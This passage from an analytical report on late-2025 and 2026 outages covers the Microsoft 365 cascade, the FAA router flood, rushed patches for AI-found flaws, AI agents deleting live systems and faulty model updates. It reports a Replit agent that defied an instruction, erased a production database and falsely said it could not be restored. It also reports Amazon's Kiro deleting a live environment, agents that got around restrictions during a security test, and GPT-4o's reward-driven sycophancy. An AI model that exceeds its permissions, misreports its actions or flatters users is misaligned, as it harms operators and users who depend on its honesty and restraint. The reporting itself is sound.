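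Restarting servers failed for the same reason. A server that came back alone immediately received the traffic waiting for all the others. In the example, one restarted server would receive 800 requests a second, eight times what it can handle, plus everything that had built up while it was down. All ten servers would have to return together to carry that traffic while the defect remained, but nine would be enough once it was removed. Removing the defect first and then restarting the servers in groups therefore made sense. Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure.

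The defect was slow to remove because it was old. Microsoft has several ways to undo a bad update, including *feature flags*, settings that switch off a piece of code without reinstalling anything, but these work best on recent changes. Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive, wrote that for a defect several months old they were "unable to quickly revert the change". Engineers had to write a new update that restored the Windows code's earlier behaviour. They installed it on groups of servers, first in Asia and the Pacific, then in Europe.

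Knight Capital's staff also reverted to earlier code, which made their losses much worse. Microsoft's engineers took many hours longer but reversed only the part that was causing the failures. The comparison is a little unfair to Knight, whose staff had far less time to act.

In the formula for the size of a loss, *N* was very large and *T* was up to a day, though some users had partial access at times. Recovery was quicker than after the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 because Microsoft had to repair only its own servers, and users' programs reconnected by themselves. However, Microsoft's customers could do nothing to speed up the work, whereas in 2024 an airline with good technicians could get its own machines running again within hours.

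### Lost email and the promised repairs

Some emails never arrived, and some security functions did not work properly during the outage, according to WinFuture's *Microsoft-Ausfall* (2026). The final report corrected early reports that no email had been lost. Microsoft had given incoming messages extra time to arrive, so that senders' systems would not return them as undeliverable. A missing message can do more harm than a late one, since neither the sender nor the recipient may know that anything has gone wrong.

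Microsoft had finished the most urgent repair, restoring the earlier Windows code, by the time the outage ended. According to 365Fanatic, its further steps run into 2027, and some have no date yet. The dates are not binding, since under a legal notice at the front of the final report, readers should not treat the document as a commitment by Microsoft.

Restoring the code removes one defect, but any other defect that stops servers under heavy load could start the same kind of cascade. Barriers that keep failures from spreading between regions would limit the damage whatever the cause, as would gateways that reject traffic beyond their capacity. A second gateway for Exchange Online would also help, but it would probably cost the most because it would need enough capacity for a service that Microsoft has so far found too large to move.

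## The router fault that grounded US flights in November 2026

On 13 November 2026, just over four hours after Microsoft's email outage ended, a flood of data disrupted radar and radio at most of the centres that direct high-altitude flights in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for almost five hours. Every aircraft in the air landed safely, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The disruption began while a technician was installing a router, a device that passes data between parts of a network, at a remote radio site in Arkansas.

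### How radar and radio reach the controllers

Each of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic controls an area far larger than one radar or radio can cover, so controllers rely on many remote sites. Radar sites send them aircraft positions, and radio sites relay their conversations with pilots who would otherwise be out of range.

L3Harris, a contractor, owns and operates the network that links these sites to the centres. Part of the network uses an older method, time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection a fixed slot in a repeating cycle. Newer equipment splits data into packets that share a line. L3Harris is replacing the network's copper wires with optical fibre and has finished more than 70% of the work, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Until it finishes, old and new equipment have to work together. L3Harris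 connects them with devices from Juniper Networks, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

A shared network is much cheaper than a separate line from every site to every centre, but it lets a fault at one site reach centres that don't need that site's data.

### From a failed installation to a national halt

L3Harris first tried and failed to install the router at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. Its technician tried again on Friday 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House of Representatives subcommittee that the technician forced the change through. The change set off a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line, and the signals spread across the network, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

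The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The attempts disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 centres, and the disruption spread to several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the FAA stopped all departures. Investigators found excess traffic at two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*.

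A rate of 200 to 250 attempts a second is low by current standards, as an ordinary web server can handle thousands. The age of the equipment probably mattered as much as the rate of attempts. The FAA blamed the old part of the network and said its modernisation programme was not at fault. That is only partly convincing, because the technician was at El Dorado to replace copper with fibre.

Disconnecting two sites is simple, so most of the delay was probably spent finding them. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find them.

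### How a few messages become a flood

Routers sometimes need to send the same message to many devices, for example to announce that they have joined the network. In a *broadcast*, each router that receives the message passes a copy to all its neighbours except the one that sent it. This works well as long as the network contains no loops.

Suppose four routers, A, B, C and D, follow that rule, and A broadcasts one message. The table shows how many copies are in transit at each step.

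| How the routers are connected | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In a line, A to B to C to D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In a ring, with D also linked to A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every router linked to every other | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1,536 | 1,572,864 |

In the line, the message reaches D and stops. In the ring, two copies circulate forever, and every new broadcast adds two more. When every router has a link to every other, each copy produces two new ones at the next step, so the number of copies doubles. If a step took a thousandth of a second and the links could carry the traffic, one message would become more than 1.5 million copies in a fiftieth of a second.

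The ring differs from the line by only one link. Engineers add spare links so that a network can survive a broken cable, and any spare link can close a loop. To prevent a flood, routers can keep a spare link switched off until they need it, ignore messages they have already seen, or discard a message after a set number of steps. With a limit of ten steps, one broadcast in the fully linked network would still produce 3,069 copies before stopping.

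Something similar may have happened at El Dorado. Bedford testified that the flood started on a backup line, and Duffy described a "loop of data". But Hanson points out that L3Harris did not explain why the flood reached centres across the country. Devices that cannot connect usually try again, which may also have added to the traffic.

A router can spread a flood while working exactly as configured, whereas a load cascade like Microsoft's spreads because servers fail when they take over the work of others.

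### Competing accounts of the cause

L3Harris published its explanation on 30 November, the day before Bedford testified. Duffy appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, had already defended the Juniper device, according to *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026).

| | What went wrong | What should change |
|---|---|---|
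| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent switch from copper to fibre made this worse | The router manufacturer should modify its software |
| Bedford | The technician forced through an installation on a faulty fibre line | The FAA should fix the weakness in the network and watch its contractor more closely |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and monitored the network poorly | L3Harris should monitor better, and the FAA should supervise it more strictly |
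| HPE | The device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary multicasting feature switched on | HPE has announced no change to its software |

Multicasting resembles broadcasting but sends a message only to a chosen group of devices.

All four accounts could be largely true. Two types of router might be incompatible in a way that causes harm only when someone leaves a particular feature on and a bad fibre line diverts traffic onto copper. The incompatibility and the setting would then be latent defects, and the fibre fault would be part of the trigger. The parties mainly disagree about who should have prevented the combination, and a lot of money may depend on the answer.

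L3Harris did not say which manufacturer it had asked for new software, and HPE said on 1 December that it had not been asked. The request may have gone to Cisco, which made the older routers and has not commented on the ground stop, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

The inquiries had settled little by 2 December. Bedford called the bad installation only the preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). After testifying, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. He listed possible problems with the company's testing before installation, the installation itself, and the company's monitoring and response, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to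 Senators* (2026).

The FAA switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. It could do this without waiting for agreement on the cause, because the change should help whether the underlying mistake lay in the software, the settings or the installation. Duffy told senators that "this particular incident will not happen again", which is plausible, though a different kind of flood could still occur.

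### Why installing one router at a time did not help

L3Harris was replacing its equipment site by site, which looks like a cautious staged rollout. Officials said it had installed the same Juniper device at least 68 times without trouble, and the technician at El Dorado had done such work many times. However, another router had malfunctioned in Texas a few weeks earlier, which gave some warning.

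A run of 68 successes is weaker evidence than it seems. If one installation in a hundred caused a flood, 68 in a row would still go smoothly about half the time. The fibre fault also made El Dorado different from a normal site, so the earlier successes may have had little bearing on it.

More seriously, going site by site did not limit the harm from a bad installation. CrowdStrike's file crashed only the computers that received it, so sending it to 1% of machines would have confined the damage to that 1%. But a router on a shared network can disrupt equipment hundreds of miles away. A staged rollout reduces *N* in the formula for the size of a loss only if each new part cannot cause harm beyond its own stage.

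Officials had misjudged the site's position in the network. When a senator asked Duffy why anyone was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon, he replied that his department had seen El Dorado as a very remote place with "limited to no impact on the national airspace", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. That reasonably described the site's radio, which serves only nearby aircraft, but not its router, which could send messages to the rest of the network.

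The network could have kept the flood local by automatically cutting off any site that made far more connection attempts than usual. This would have done within seconds what L3Harris eventually did by hand. Such a limit would sometimes disconnect a healthy radar or radio site by mistake, and controllers would lose its data, but that is a much smaller problem than unreliable data at 17 centres, particularly if neighbouring radars cover the same airspace.

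### Supervising the contractor

Similar mistakes had disrupted US flights before. In 2009 an outage delayed 820 flights. The inspector general found that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had caused it by misconfiguring a router. In 2023 the FAA halted departures nationwide after contract workers deleted critical files from the system that warns pilots of hazards.

Duffy conceded that his department had not supervised L3Harris closely enough. Senator Tammy Duckworth argued that the department had to supervise contractors at every step and should fire them or change their contracts if it could not. Duffy replied that people with the necessary skills were hard to find. This is a common problem in outsourcing, because a customer that hires a contractor for its skills may no longer have enough expertise of its own to check the work.

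The two sides also disagreed about access to the logs of the failed installation. Duffy told senators that he could not get them because L3Harris owned them. L3Harris said the FAA had had full access since 14 November, when FAA staff began reviewing the logs at the company's headquarters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). Both statements could be accurate if FAA staff could read the logs there but did not have a copy. Either way, the FAA depended on the company under investigation for evidence about the airspace the FAA manages. A contract could avoid this by requiring the contractor to send the FAA copies of its logs continuously.

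The FAA plans to hire another company to monitor L3Harris. A second company may notice trouble sooner, but the FAA will still need enough experts of its own to judge between the two if they disagree.

### The ground stop as a safe state

A ground stop keeps aircraft at their departure airports. About 3,500 were already flying when this one began, and all landed safely. Medical, police and military flights continued. The FAA ordered the stop "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*.

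Air traffic cannot reach this safe state at once, because aircraft in flight must still land. If their remaining flight times were spread evenly between zero and four hours, about 875 of the 3,500 would still have been in the air after three hours. During that time controllers still needed radar and radio, and they had enough of both because the outage was partial. If every screen and radio had failed, the ground stop would have kept other aircraft from taking off but done little for those already in the air, whose pilots would have had to rely on procedures for lost communications and on collision-avoidance equipment.

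Stopping flights was also expensive. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, although the FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation. By 16 November the total had reached about 18,000, no doubt partly because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. More than 1.5 million passengers had their travel disrupted, according to BNN Bloomberg. Delta's estimate of its loss in the CrowdStrike outage equals about $71,000 per cancelled flight. At that rate, the major airlines' first-day cancellations would have cost about $645 million, though part of that loss would have had other causes.

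The FAA could accept such a loss more easily than Knight Capital's staff could in 2012. It does not sell tickets, so airlines and their passengers bore most of the loss, while the FAA would have taken much of the blame for a collision. Perrow's worry about owners who keep dangerous systems running under competitive pressure applies less to a public body that can stop every airline at once.

### Which infrastructure can stop safely?

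Stopping works best when the danger comes from the activity itself. Aircraft and trains are dangerous mainly because they move, so keeping them still removes most of the risk. A stockbroker can also stop sending orders, though this does some harm to its customers. But stopping a service that people need to stay alive puts them in danger.

| System | What stopping does | What must continue |
|---|---|---|
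| Air traffic | Keeps aircraft on the ground | Radar and radio for aircraft already flying |
| Railways | Holds trains at red signals | Air and a way out for passengers in tunnels |
| Nuclear power plants | Ends the chain reaction | Cooling, because the fuel still produces heat |
| Electricity grids | Cuts off power to customers | Supply to hospitals, water pumps and home medical equipment |
| Emergency telephone lines | Leaves callers without help | The whole service |

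Nuclear plants are a hard case because reactors still need cooling after the reaction stops. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down as designed when the earthquake struck in 2011, but three of them melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling.

The harm from an outage also depends on how long it lasts. Most shops can take cash for an hour if card payments fail, but after several days some customers might be unable to buy food. Many hospitals have generators that can power them through a short blackout but will eventually run out of fuel.

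Operators can sometimes provide a reduced service when shutting down completely is too dangerous. A grid operator can cut power to one district to keep it on in the rest, and a hospital can go back to paper records. Emergency lines need a second call route that runs on different software, because people in an emergency cannot wait for the network to recover.

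## AI-found flaws, rushed patches and AI agents in live systems

In the week after the Microsoft outage and the ground stop, systems failed at the bank JPMorgan Chase and at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence. Several officials and executives blamed security repairs, or *patches*, that organisations were rushing to install because AI models had found so many flaws. If they are right, AI contributed to these outages by correctly identifying flaws. In other cases, AI agents have caused outages directly by deleting live systems they had permission to change.

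### The outages at US banks and the NSA

On Monday 16 November, thousands of bank customers had trouble reaching their accounts or sending money. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in an on-premises hardware system, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). The bank said customers elsewhere noticed delays only when dealing with Chase. Some of those delays affected Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, although Zelle's own network kept working. Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reported that transactions were back to normal by the evening.

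The next day NSANet, which the agency's staff use to exchange classified information, went offline. The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important functions were still working. It gave no further details of the cause or extent (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

The link to AI first came from three unnamed people familiar with private talks, who told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws in conversations with members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) repeated this account in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* without verifying it. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar but more cautious argument in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement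 on Network Outages* (2026). His spokesperson was more definite, and is quoted in Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) as linking botched patches to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. The spokesperson and the newspaper's sources may have relied on the same conversations, so their accounts may not be separate evidence.

Better evidence came on 24 November, when Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, said that real-time AI cybersecurity patching was causing recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan spoke on the record and is well placed to know what the bank was installing. But a bank looks better if its outages come from diligent repairs than from neglect, and Moynihan had no obvious way of knowing what happened at the NSA.

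| Outage | Operator's public explanation | Evidence for a rushed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect in a July update, which took effect under heavy load | Weak, since Microsoft released the update over several weeks |
| US flights, 13 November | A flood of data during the installation of a router | None, since the technician was replacing old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in a hardware system | Unnamed sources and Warner's spokesperson |
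| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Unnamed sources and Warner's spokesperson |
| Glitches at banks, November | Real-time AI cybersecurity patching, according to Bank of America | Its chief executive, on the record |

A bad patch could have introduced the bug JPMorgan described, but the bank did not say where the bug came from. The NSA's explanation fits a bad patch slightly less well, because although installing patches is a normal part of maintenance, "scheduled" and "routine" are odd words for an emergency repair.

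Even the number of banks that had outages is unclear. Bussewitz and Sweet reported that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services that Monday, while Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week. Some of the difference may be because customers usually can't tell which bank is holding up a late payment.

### Did the outages have a common cause?

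Administration officials said that the outages were not connected and that none was a cyberattack, Stanciuc reported. Witnesses at a House hearing also saw no sign of coordinated attacks, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the many organisations that were patching and upgrading their systems at around the same time. He said in an interview that companies were patching on a much larger scale than before, according to Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026).

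Clayton's explanation and the claim that the outages were unconnected can both be true. A mistake at JPMorgan could not have spread to the NSA's classified network, but both organisations may have been in a hurry for the same reason. Such pressure makes failures more likely everywhere, so several are more likely to happen in one week.

Several large outages can also happen in one week by chance. If they occurred at random at an average of two a week, about 5% of weeks, or two or three a year, would have five or more. After the first two in November, journalists were also looking for others and may have reported some they would normally have ignored.

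Clayton's account covers upgrades of every kind, so it can include the router in Arkansas. But replacing old copper lines is ordinary modernisation, which the FAA would have wanted even if no AI model had found a flaw. The two largest outages of the month therefore give little support to the theory about AI-found flaws. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes well beyond the evidence, since neither the banks as a group nor the NSA had publicly admitted this. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted that neither the NSA nor the FAA had identified AI-driven security updates as a shared cause.

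A rushed patch is a plausible explanation for the failures at JPMorgan and the NSA, and a likely one for at least some of the trouble at Bank of America. To confirm it, JPMorgan and the NSA would have to say which change caused each failure and why they made it when they did.

### More patches and less testing

The increase in patches is much better documented than its effects. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc, who cites the Wall Street Journal. Forlini reports that Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The work cost the bank hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026).

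If the share of changes that go wrong stays the same, an organisation that makes eight times as many changes should expect eight times as many failures. But that share will probably rise, because if the same staff have to test all the changes, they will have an eighth of the time for each. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, told Forlini that there isn't always time to test every update fully.

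The failure rates in this example are invented, because none of the officials and executives who blamed patches gave a real one:

| Fixes per month | Share that go wrong | Expected failures per month | Chance of at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 170 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 1,400 | 2 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 94% |

An organisation in the first row has a bad month about twice a year, while one in the last row has a good month less than once a year.

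The table exaggerates how many separate changes a bank makes, because Microsoft combines its fixes into a few large updates and many of the fixes are for products the bank doesn't use. But when an update with hundreds of fixes causes a failure, it takes longer to find the one responsible. Fixes can also interfere with one another. Among 170 fixes there are about 14,000 possible pairs, and among 1,400 there are about 980,000, or 68 times as many. Almost all of those pairs are harmless, but there are too many to test.

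Installing patches also uses up spare capacity. Many patches require a restart, and while one server restarts, others must do its work. Microsoft's gateways failed in November partly because maintenance had removed some servers while traffic was high. An organisation that restarts many machines at once to finish quickly has less spare capacity if something else fails. This may be what the Washington Sun's sources meant when they said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

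The people approving the patches may not know enough to catch a dangerous one. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. An AI model can find a flaw by studying one program, but judging whether a repair is safe requires knowing what else depends on that program. In a bank with decades of software, that knowledge may exist only in the memory of a few employees, and 1,000 new contractors will not have it.

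### The cost of leaving a flaw open

Organisations have good reason to install patches quickly. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. AI tools make this faster too. A staged rollout leaves the last machines to be patched exposed for longest.

Shah regards the outages as a failure of implementation, but Steinhauer sees them as part of a necessary phase in which the number of discovered flaws will peak and then decline as organisations repair their software. He compares the work to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. The comparison is fair about the stakes, but a highway department announces a closure in advance and arranges a detour, whereas the November outages were more like accidental damage caused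 by the repair itself.

Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on the flaw. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and an outage costs $10 million. Testing then saves $10,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $100 million, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through the flaw during that week is below 1 in 10,000.

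A flaw that attackers are already using is far above that threshold, so the organisation should patch it at once and accept the risk of an outage. A flaw in a program that outsiders can't reach may be far below it. Attackers have historically used only a small share of known flaws, so most patches could probably wait for proper testing if organisations knew which ones. AI makes it harder to judge which patches can wait, because attackers may now be able to exploit flaws that once took too much work.

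Outages and break-ins also differ in ways that a single dollar figure doesn't capture. Staff notice an outage quickly and can usually end it within a day or so, whereas a break-in may go unnoticed for months and the victim cannot get stolen data back. Someone who finds these differences important will accept more outages than the calculation alone would justify.

### Two agents that deleted live systems

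In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming company Replit and describing the project in public posts. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

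The agent could do this because its tools gave it direct access to the live database. Lemkin's instruction was only text in their conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it by returning the database to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never be possible. The company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, and added a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

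The damage was small because the agent worked for one customer and an earlier copy of the database existed. If Lemkin had believed what the agent told him about the copy, he might have lost the data permanently. An operator who relies on an agent's account of its own actions is in a similar position to the control room staff in Ohio, who trusted an alarm system that had stopped working.

The second case occurred at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report of February 2026, which relied on unnamed employees, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro deleted the system's environment to recreate it, causing a 13-hour disruption.

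Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected because someone had misconfigured the access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. By default, Kiro asks for approval before it acts. Amazon also said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, the service that shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one region of mainland China. Customers could manage without it for half a day, but losing the servers that run their websites would have been far more serious. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems.

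Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a standard way to repair a test system, because nobody depends on it and a clean start is often the quickest fix. The command and the plan can both be free of anything a programmer would call a bug. As with Leveson's valve, the action was dangerous because of its place in the system.

### Errors of permission or errors of AI?

Amazon's argument is strong. People deleted live databases by mistake long before AI agents existed, and an agent without permission to delete a database cannot do it, however poor its judgment. The remedies also support Amazon's argument, because a second reviewer and a separate live database protect against mistakes by people, scripts and models alike.

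But whether a permission is safe depends on who uses it. Companies often give experienced engineers more access than their daily work requires because they expect that an engineer who wants to fix a small fault will not delete the whole system. That expectation is an unwritten safeguard. When the engineer gives an agent the same access, the safeguard disappears even though the access settings stay the same.

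Agents also make it easy to confuse an instruction with a permission. In conventional software, a rule against changing the live database is a setting, and the software either enforces it or doesn't. An agent receives the rule as an ordinary sentence and usually follows it, so the sentence seems like a control, but Lemkin's experience shows that it only makes the forbidden action less likely.

Even if agents are as careful as people, they can cause more accidents because they work faster. Suppose an engineer and an agent each make one destructive mistake in 10,000 changes. An engineer who makes 20 changes a day will make such a mistake about once every two years (500 working days). An agent that makes 1,000 changes a day will make one about every ten days. Permissions that caused a tolerable number of accidents with people can therefore cause too many with agents.

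These accidents required both the permission and the agent's choice, so blaming only one is misleading. Permissions are easier to fix, because an administrator needs only a minute to remove an agent's power to delete a database, while nobody can yet guarantee that a model will never choose to delete one. That is a reason to fix permissions first, but the model's judgment still matters, because an agent needs some permissions to be useful and can make mistakes within them.

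### AI agents on call

Most companies that run large online services keep engineers *on call*, taking turns to respond when something breaks. The software developer Boris Tane argues that AI agents can now do most of this work. Tane wants agents to receive the alerts, investigate them and repair what they can. They would wake a person only for a really new problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane has started a company based on this idea, and so has a financial interest in it.

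The earlier accidents give Tane some support. An agent could have read all 97 warning emails that Knight Capital's staff overlooked within seconds of receiving them. At FirstEnergy, an agent comparing the silent alarms with the live readings could have noticed the mismatch while the operators were busy on the telephone.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, accepts much of this but expects trouble. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), he treats an on-call agent as a control system, which observes a service and acts to keep it healthy. Under Ashby's law, a controller must be more complex to handle a greater variety of conditions. AI agents are complex enough to handle a very wide variety, so they might succeed. But their complexity also makes their behaviour harder to predict, and Hochstein thinks that unexpected behaviour by complex control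 systems contributes to the worst failures. His examples include the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Hochstein expects agents to fix many ordinary incidents and then meet one they cannot fix. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise this and call a person, but Hochstein fears that it will try several repairs first and make the situation worse. Engineers would then face the original problem together with the effects of every attempted repair. They might even have to work against agents that are still making changes.

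Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written a paper on this risk, similarly says in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make one wrong decision and then add to the damage by acting further on it. Venkata's scenario begins with an agent restarting an unhealthy service. Restarts did not help Microsoft's overloaded gateways in November. After a few failed restarts, a person will probably stop and think. An agent might do the same, or it might restart servers hundreds of times.

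People also make things worse with failed repairs, as Knight's staff did, but Hochstein argues that agents will make unfamiliar mistakes. Engineers can often guess what a colleague has tried because they would have tried it themselves, but they have no such intuition about an agent. He doubts that better models will solve this, since a more capable model won't necessarily think more like a person.

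Hochstein's main evidence is weaker than his reasoning. It comes from OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Those agents deliberately got around restrictions, which is a different problem from making a mistake during a repair. The incident shows that agents can act in ways their operators never expected, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in routine operations work. The failure Hochstein described was a prediction when he wrote in August 2026.

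Tane and Hochstein could both be right, because Tane is mainly concerned with ordinary incidents and Hochstein with rare ones. Suppose a service has 100 incidents a year and people take an hour to fix each, for a total of 100 hours. An agent fixes 95 of them in five minutes each. In four others it tries for 15 minutes and then calls a person, who needs the usual hour. Those 99 incidents take about 13 hours in all. In the last one the agent makes things worse. The yearly total is still lower than it was without the agent unless that incident lasts more than about 87 hours, or roughly three and a half days.

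That comparison is based only on time. If the agent's attempted repairs also spread the failure from one service to ten of the same size, the company loses ten times as much each hour, and the break-even point falls below nine hours.

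## Faulty updates to widely used AI models

An AI agent can start making new mistakes when the company that supplies its model changes the model, even if nobody has touched the agent's permissions or instructions. A single update can reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of changes that made their models worse. Their usual tests mostly missed the problems, and user complaints played a large part in exposing them.

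### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

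The problem arose in *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, *reward signals* score them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

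Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.30 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 after one change and by 0.06 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06, so training favours flattery.

Microsoft had never tested the combination of conditions that brought down its gateways, but OpenAI did test the combined model:

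- Its standard evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
- Its safety evaluations were mostly about harm that a malicious user could do with the model.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the experts who tried it by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

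None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap, since they used wildcards and so never read the missing value. The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well in both training and the trial.

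OpenAI released the update despite the expert testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. A company can't cancel every release over a tester's vague worry, but OpenAI could have delayed this one while someone worked out what the testers had noticed and wrote a test for it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in full use for three to four days. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, ChatGPT's users had nothing to repair, because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. Restoring the old version fixed the problem for everyone, though it could not undo the effects of any bad advice people had already followed.

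OpenAI has since made sycophancy tests part of its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

### Three faults in running Claude

In August and September 2025, several of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers although Anthropic had not retrained them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each.

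A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the more likely ones. Two of the faults disrupted this step on Google's TPU chips.

| Fault | What it did | Known extent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Began on 4 September, complete on 18 September |
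| Wrong TPU setting, from 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine; no share published | 2 September |
| Compiler defect, exposed on 25 or 26 August | Sometimes discarded the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

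The routing error grew after 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and peaked two days later. The error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. The error was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

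The compiler defect had a longer history. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and Google's sometimes increased the precision of a calculation to make it run faster. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could disagree. Suppose the first step calculates a probability of 0.3012 for that token, and the second keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses a rounded figure of 0.3008 for the same token, it discards the most probable token.

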